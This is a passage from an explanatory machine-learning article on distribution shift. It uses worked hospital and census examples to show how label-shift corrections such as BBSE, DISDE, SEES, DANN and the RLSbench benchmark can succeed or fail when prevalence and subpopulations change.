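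Considering how bad each kind of error is solves part of the problem. In the toy case, a woman whose X-ray looks ill has a 25% chance of being ill. If a missed case is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should flag her, and it would then find 75% of the ill women. But it would still flag every healthy man, because even a man whose X-ray looks healthy has a 75% chance of being ill.

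Adaptation also depends on the quality of the training labels. If doctors in the training population often overlooked a disease in women, the classifier would learn that women rarely have it, and adaptation would start from that mistake. Sun and colleagues warn that their method could absorb differences in label quality between populations and produce biased results. They recommend checking whether a particular use of sensitive information is beneficial and acknowledge that there can be valid reasons to avoid using it altogether.

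These arguments don't settle whether accuracy or equal treatment should take priority, but a hospital can measure the trade-off by comparing error rates for ill and healthy patients of each sex. Leaving sex out of the patient's record won't remove its influence, since the classifier can infer sex from the X-ray. If the hospital wants diagnoses that don't depend on sex, it has to train the classifier for that, for example by balancing the class-attribute pairs, and then check that the error rates are equal.

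## When both proportions change or the wrong shift is assumed

During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive tests changed, along with the age of the people infected, their treatment and the virus. Garg and colleagues use this example to show that the label shift assumption can fail even where it seems most natural. Correcting a classifier only for the new prevalence can then make its predictions worse, and the problem may not be detectable from unlabelled data.

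### An estimate of a shift that never happened

Suppose a disease has an easy subtype and a hard one. A classifier flags 95% of patients with the easy subtype, 45% of those with the hard subtype and 10% of healthy people. These rates are the same everywhere, but the subtype mix differs between the training data and a new hospital:

| | Training | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, easy subtype | 27% | 15% |
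| Ill, hard subtype | 3% | 15% |
| Healthy | 70% | 70% |
| Ill patients flagged | 90% | 70% |
| All patients flagged | 34% | 28% |

This is subpopulation shift without label shift, since prevalence is 30% in both populations. But the hospital sees only that the classifier flags fewer patients. The confusion-matrix method (BBSE) assumes that the old true and false positive rates of 90% and 10% still hold, so it estimates prevalence as (0.28 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 22.5%. A test for label shift would probably also indicate a change in prevalence, because with 1,000 patients from each population, a fall from 34% to 28% in the share flagged is almost three standard errors.

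Correcting the classifier's probabilities with this estimate does real damage:

| Probability of illness | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 79.4% | 4.5% |
| After correction to 22.5% | 72.3% | 3.1% |
| True value at the new hospital | 75.0% | 12.5% |

For patients without a flag, the correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction. One in eight of them is ill, but the hospital would estimate about one in thirty.

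More unlabelled patients wouldn't help. If the hospital doesn't know the subtype mix, the share of ill patients flagged, s, could be anything from 45% to 95%. The prevalence that explains the flags is then

π = 0.18 / (s − 0.1)

which ranges from 21% to 51%. Every value in that range fits the data equally well.

The hospital could also assume covariate shift, in which case a flag still means a 79.4% chance of illness and no flag a 4.5% chance. Averaging these probabilities over the new patients gives a prevalence of 25.5%, which is also wrong. Tasche (2023) notes in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that one cannot tell from labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs whether label shift or covariate shift has occurred.

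### What removes the ambiguity

The hospital could use outputs that separate the subtypes. Suppose the classifier can mark its flags as typical or unusual, at these rates:

| Output | Easy subtype | Hard subtype | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical flag | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Unusual flag | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| No flag | 5% | 55% | 90% |

The overall flag rates are still 95%, 45% and 10%. At the new hospital, 17.75% of patients get a typical flag and 10.25% an unusual one. If e and h are the shares of patients with the easy and the hard subtype, then

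0.05 + 0.85 · e = 0.1775

0.05 + 0.35 · h = 0.1025

Both shares are 15%, so prevalence is 30%. This is BBSE with the subtypes as classes, and it works because label shift holds for the finer labels. Measuring the three columns requires subtype labels in the training data. Without those labels, the hospital would need the more demanding methods for latent groups.

The new hospital could instead label some of its patients, for example with a laboratory test. A random sample of 100 would estimate the prevalence with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, whatever the subtype mix. Also using the classifier would reduce the standard error to about 3.6 points with the same number of tests. The hospital already knows from its unlabelled data that the classifier flags 28% of patients, so it only needs to estimate the illness rates among flagged and unflagged patients, which it could do by testing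 34 flagged and 66 unflagged patients.

Testing patients without a flag is important. Hospitals often test only the patients a classifier has flagged, and here the results would be reassuring because 75% of flagged patients are ill, compared with 79% in training. Missed cases rose from 10% to 30% of all ill patients, but they would never appear in the hospital's data.

### Checks and their blind spots

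The same labelled sample can test the label shift assumption. If the assumption holds, the classifier's error rates within each class should match those measured in training. A random sample of 100 patients contains about 30 ill ones, which is usually enough to detect that the share of them flagged has fallen from 90% to 70%. Detecting a fall to only 85% would take about 300 ill patients, or a sample of 1,000. Equal error rates also don't prove that the inputs within each class look the same, since a classifier can make equally many mistakes on different kinds of patients.

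Unlabelled data allow a weaker check. Lecestre explains that under label shift, the new inputs are a mixture of the training classes in new proportions. The same must be true of any output computed from the inputs. If the classifier outputs only "flag" or "no flag", this check is almost useless here, because any flag rate between 10% and 90% is consistent with some prevalence.

The more detailed outputs do reveal the problem, even without subtype labels. In training, 8.5% of ill patients and 5% of healthy people get an unusual flag, so no mixture of the two groups can have a rate above 8.5%. The new hospital's rate is 10.25%. The likelihood method would still return an estimate of about 19%, which is worse than BBSE's 22.5%. But if 19% of patients were ill, about 57 of 1,000 should have an unusual flag, whereas the hospital would find about 102.

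In *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, Tasche describes this situation for EM, which can converge to a prevalence that implies a different distribution of inputs from the one observed. For example, if each of two classes produces a bell curve, no mixture of them can have three peaks. A poor fit shows that label shift isn't the whole explanation, but not what else has changed. The example with simple flags shows that even a good fit is little proof that only label shift occurred.

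Robust estimation doesn't solve the problem either. Lecestre's guarantee covers maximum likelihood when a small share of inputs belongs to none of the training classes. Here, the surplus of hard cases makes up about 13% of all patients, which is not small. An estimator that excluded them would underestimate prevalence, at 19%, because these patients are ill.

Another check needs recorded attributes but no new labels. Tasche's 2023 paper suggests dividing patients into groups, for instance by age and sex, and applying the confusion-matrix method to each group with that group's own error rates. Under label shift, the combined result must agree with the estimate for everyone together. The earlier example of two hospitals with different age mixes shows how this works. The classifier flags everyone with a shadow:

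| Patients | Ill flagged in training | Healthy flagged in training | All flagged at new hospital | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 80% | 2% | 5.9% | 5% |
| 70 and over | 60% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone together | 70% | 3.4% | 17.2% | 20.7% |

At the new hospital, 80% of patients are 70 or older, so the two age groups give a combined prevalence of 17%, which is the true value. The difference from 20.7% shows that label shift doesn't hold. But if the groups are unrelated to what changed, the estimates will match but both be wrong. In the subtype example, dividing patients by age would give 22.5% again if the subtypes were equally common at all ages.

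### Splitting a loss in accuracy into its sources

If a classifier has become less accurate, a hospital may care more about what to do next than about naming the shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method called DISDE to help with that decision. It needs enough labelled deployment data to evaluate the classifier, but less than training a new one would require.

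The difficulty is that a change in p(y|x) is measurable only for inputs that occur in both populations. DISDE therefore constructs a *shared distribution*, which concentrates on such inputs:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Let r_p(x) and r_q(x) be the average loss on input x in training and in deployment, and let E_p, E_s and E_q be averages over the three distributions of inputs. The total change in loss is then a sum of three terms:

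- E_s[r_p] − E_p[r_p] is the loss from seeing more of the difficult inputs that already occurred in training.
- E_s[r_q] − E_s[r_p] is the loss from a changed relationship between inputs and classes.
- E_q[r_q] − E_s[r_q] is the loss from inputs that were rare or absent in training.

In an invented example, suppose age is the only input that matters:

| Age | Training share | Deployment share | Shared distribution | Training error | Deployment error |
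|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 70 and over | 20% | 80% | 50% | 15% | 25% |

The overall error rises from 7% to 21%. Moving from the training ages to the shared ages adds 3 percentage points, switching to the deployment error rates adds 5, and moving to the deployment ages adds 6.

Real inputs are too varied for such a table. DISDE trains a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs and gives more weight to examples whose origin is hard to guess. If both populations contribute the same number of examples, a training example's weight is proportional to the probability that its input came from deployment.

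Cai and colleagues tested this by using census data to predict whether someone has a job. They trained a model on people in West Virginia and deliberately left out education. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between inputs and employment, which is correct because education affects employment and wasn't one of the model's inputs. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

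They also trained models on samples with too many young people. When the sample had nobody over 25, DISDE attributed most of the loss to unfamiliar inputs, and collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When older people were present but under-represented, more of the loss came from difficult inputs of kinds already in the training data, and reweighting that data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

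DISDE can also use the class in place of the input, which makes it a test for label shift. In the subtype example, the classifier's error rate rises from 10% to 16%. Prevalence hasn't changed, so both prevalence terms are zero and the entire six-point increase comes from changes within the classes. This diagnosis is correct and is the opposite of BBSE's. However, the user has to choose what DISDE compares, and Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

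### Letting a few features change with the class

A less restrictive assumption can sometimes replace label shift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose *sparse joint shift*. The class and a few features may change together in any way, but the other features keep their distribution once the class and those few features are fixed:

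q(x_other | x_few, y) = p(x_other | x_few, y)

For example, a company might lose more customers in some states and fewer in others, while departing customers within each state look the same as before. If the company knows that state is the relevant feature, this is the familiar shift over class-attribute pairs, but Chen and colleagues don't assume that anyone knows which features are relevant.

Their method, SEES, looks for weights on the training data that reproduce the new inputs. The weights may depend only on the class and a limited number of features. For features with a few possible values, it works like this:

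1. Choose a candidate feature, such as age, or a small set of features.
2. Find a weight for each combination of its values and the class, so that the weighted training data match the new data as closely as possible.
3. Repeat this for every candidate and keep the best match.
4. Calculate the classifier's accuracy on the weighted training data, which estimates its accuracy on the new data.

The answer is unique only if the remaining features differ enough between the classes. These features play the same role as the classifier's outputs in BBSE, which requires an invertible confusion matrix. If more than half of the features may shift, the change can be impossible to identify.

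Chen and colleagues tested SEES on COVID-19 test results. In the training data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. They resampled the new data so that 50% of younger people and 80% of older people tested positive, without changing the number of people in either age group. This changed the distribution of most features but not of age, so simply comparing the distribution of each feature would have missed that age was responsible. SEES correctly identified age.

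The classifier's accuracy differed by 15.5 percentage points between the two populations. SEES estimated 16.7 points and BBSE 26.3. KLIEP, a method for covariate shift, estimated only 1.6.

The advantage is smaller for shifts that the researchers didn't create. The next table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in estimating how much accuracy differs between states (for employment and income) or between years (for insurance). SEES-d is the version described above, and SEES-c is a version for continuous features.

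| Task | SEES-c | SEES-d | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES was slightly less accurate than BBSE under pure label shift, and its error often grew as more features shifted. It can also only use recorded features, so it can't explain the shift if nothing in a patient's record distinguishes the hard subtype. Tasche considers sparse joint shift a suitable assumption for estimating prevalence, but he regards the choice of features as an open problem when theory doesn't suggest any.

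### Generalized and factorizable shift

*Generalized label shift* assumes that label shift holds for some representation of the input, even if it fails for the input itself. If a new X-ray machine produces darker images, a representation that ignores brightness might look the same in each class as before. In the subtype example, the hospital could get the right prevalence by applying BBSE to a blood test that detects both subtypes equally well. Such a representation is hard to find because checking that it is stable within each class again requires labels from deployment.

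*Factorizable joint shift* instead allows the inputs and the classes to change together, as long as the importance weight of each example is a product:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = u(x) · v(y)

Factorizable joint shift is label shift if u is 1 everywhere and covariate shift if v is 1 everywhere. Tasche (2026) proves that it always amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, building on an earlier result for classification.

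Both kinds of shift can occur at the simplified pneumonia clinic. Prevalence first rises from 0.1% to 5%, which is label shift. Then a nearby practice starts referring people whose X-rays show a shadow, which doubles the number of such patients at the clinic. The referrals depend only on the X-ray, so they cause covariate shift. After the referrals, a shadow still means a 68% chance of pneumonia, but prevalence has risen to 8.5%.

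If the clinic assumed covariate shift alone, it would keep the August probability of 4%. If it assumed label shift alone, BBSE would estimate a prevalence of 11.7%, and the correction would give a patient with a shadow an 84% chance of pneumonia. Even the true prevalence would give 79% in the label-shift formula. The correct formula is

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · v(y)

which has the same form, but v(y) is no longer the ratio of the new prevalence to the old one.

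Tasche's 2023 paper reports that, in the two-class case, a factorizable joint shift exists to explain each combination of an observed input distribution and a prevalence between 0 and 1. Unlabelled data therefore don't determine the prevalence. Estimating it requires a further assumption, though someone who knows it from another source can solve for v.

The 2026 paper examines one such assumption, that v(y) equals q(y) / p(y), as in label shift. Under this assumption, EM gives the right prevalence and probabilities even if label shift doesn't fit the inputs perfectly, provided that EM converges to a suitable solution. The assumption is restrictive because it requires the change in the inputs to leave the class proportions unchanged. The clinic's referrals violate it, because people with a shadow are more likely to be ill.

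The paper also extends the analysis to continuous labels, such as the size of an insurance claim. In an example where the input has only two values, Tasche ran EM from three starting guesses. All three solutions matched the observed inputs almost perfectly but gave clearly different distributions of the label.

### Why matching the features can backfire

Many adaptation methods are designed to learn features that look the same in training and deployment, rather than to estimate proportions. The aim is for a classifier based on these features to work equally well in both. A *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN) does this with a critic, a small network trained to predict from the features which population an example came from. The main network is trained both to classify the labelled training examples and to increase the critic's error.

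If a classifier uses only features that have the same distribution in training and deployment, it must predict "ill" equally often in both populations. It will therefore make errors in at least one of them if prevalence has changed. Suppose 10% of patients are ill in training and 50% in deployment. If the classifier predicts illness for 10% of patients in both, it misses illness in at least 40% of deployment patients. If it predicts illness for 50%, it wrongly flags at least 40% of training patients. Whatever share it predicts to be ill, its error rates in the two populations add up to at least 40 percentage points.

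Cai and colleagues used DISDE to see why a DANN was no more accurate than ordinary training at classifying land use in satellite images. The training images were from before 2013, and the new ones were from 2016 or later, with a different mix of regions. The DANN lost less accuracy to changes in its features, but the relationship between features and classes changed more than it did under ordinary training, which offset this gain.

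*Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (Kharuk, 2026) separated these effects in a simulation. The task was to estimate the energy of cosmic-ray showers from the readings of nine detectors. Physicists train networks for this task on simulated showers, whose energies may be distributed differently from those of real showers. Energy is the label, here a continuous one, so a change in its distribution is label shift. The table shows the error in the estimated energy distribution, measured as the average distance the predicted energies would have to move to match the true distribution, on a scale where energies run from 0 to 1.

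| Difference between simulated and "real" showers | No adaptation | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the detector pulses | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| How quickly the signal weakens with distance | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Energy distribution only | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Signal weakening and energy distribution | 0.143 | 0.14 |

Matching the features reduced the error about tenfold in the first two rows, where the energies had the same distribution. Under pure label shift, it tripled the error, because the network was already as accurate as it could be and the only difference the critic could still detect was the energy distribution that the physicists wanted to measure. Stronger matching made training collapse. The critic's loss did not show whether adaptation had succeeded, since it reached the value for indistinguishable populations either way.

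Kharuk therefore proposes a test for when to adapt. An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an input and reconstructs it, is trained only on simulated showers. If it reconstructs the new showers just as well, they are probably of a familiar kind. The ratio of the two errors was 1.0 under pure label shift and about 20 for each of the other two single changes, so the test clearly distinguished label shift from either of them in this simulation.

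But the test can't distinguish label shift from a change in the proportions of familiar subtypes. The hard cases in the earlier example already occurred in training. Even if their reconstruction error were twice that of other patients, the ratio would be only about 1.1. A hospital could conclude that it faced pure label shift and apply the correction that gave the wrong answer.

If simulated and real showers differ in both ways, Kharuk reweights the simulated ones before matching the features. After each pass through the data, the method compares the predicted energies of the two groups and chooses weights that make their distributions agree. The critic then has to use other differences to tell the groups apart. The method worked better than an ordinary DANN when the energy distributions differed substantially, but slightly worse when they were nearly the same. The weights come from the network's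 own predictions, so errors in those predictions affect the correction.

### RLSbench

To see how widespread the problem is, Garg and colleagues built RLSbench, a benchmark for *relaxed label shift*, where prevalence can change by any amount while the inputs within each class change only moderately. They took 14 datasets of images, text and tables that already contained some change within the classes, such as between photographs and drawings of the same objects. They then resampled the deployment data to change the class proportions, which gave 560 pairs of training and deployment populations.

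They compared 13 adaptation methods with a classifier trained only on the labelled data. Some methods match the features of the labelled and new inputs, as a DANN does. Others train on the model's own predictions for the new inputs, as Noisy Student does, and others adjust a few of the model's parameters during use. Most of these methods often helped when the class proportions were stable or changed mildly. Under the most severe shifts, all of the popular methods except Noisy Student did worse than the unadapted classifier. Methods designed for simultaneous changes in class proportions and inputs often did worse than it too.

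Garg and colleagues propose a repair in two steps, which works with almost any adaptation method:

1. During training, sample the labelled data so that all classes are equally common. Do the same with the unlabelled data, using the model's current predictions as labels and updating them after every pass.
2. After training, estimate the actual class proportions with a label-shift method such as RLLS, and correct the model's outputs to match them.

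The first step keeps the adaptation method from treating a difference in class proportions as a difference in appearance. The resulting classifier is suited to equally common classes, so the second step adjusts it to the real population. When class proportions changed a lot, the two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. They changed accuracy by less than half a point when the proportions had stayed the same.

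The best method depended on the type of data. On images, FixMatch did best. It trains on confident predictions and requires them to stay the same when an image is distorted. On tables, a variant of DANN did best. On text, the unadapted classifier with its outputs corrected for label shift beat the more elaborate methods.

This correction helps even though its assumption is false in most of these datasets, probably because prevalence changed greatly while the changes within classes were more modest. An imperfect estimate of the new proportions was therefore still much better than the old ones. In the subtype example, prevalence hadn't changed, so any correction could only do harm. Garg and colleagues also found that the success of the estimates depended on how the inputs had changed, and that their results still fell short of those with ideal estimates.

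Adaptation methods can also look better than they are if researchers use deployment labels to decide when to stop training. Garg and colleagues used accuracy on held-out training data to decide, because a real user would have no deployment labels. Results under the two stopping rules differed by about 2 points on images and 8 points on tables, as much as many of the gains from the repair.
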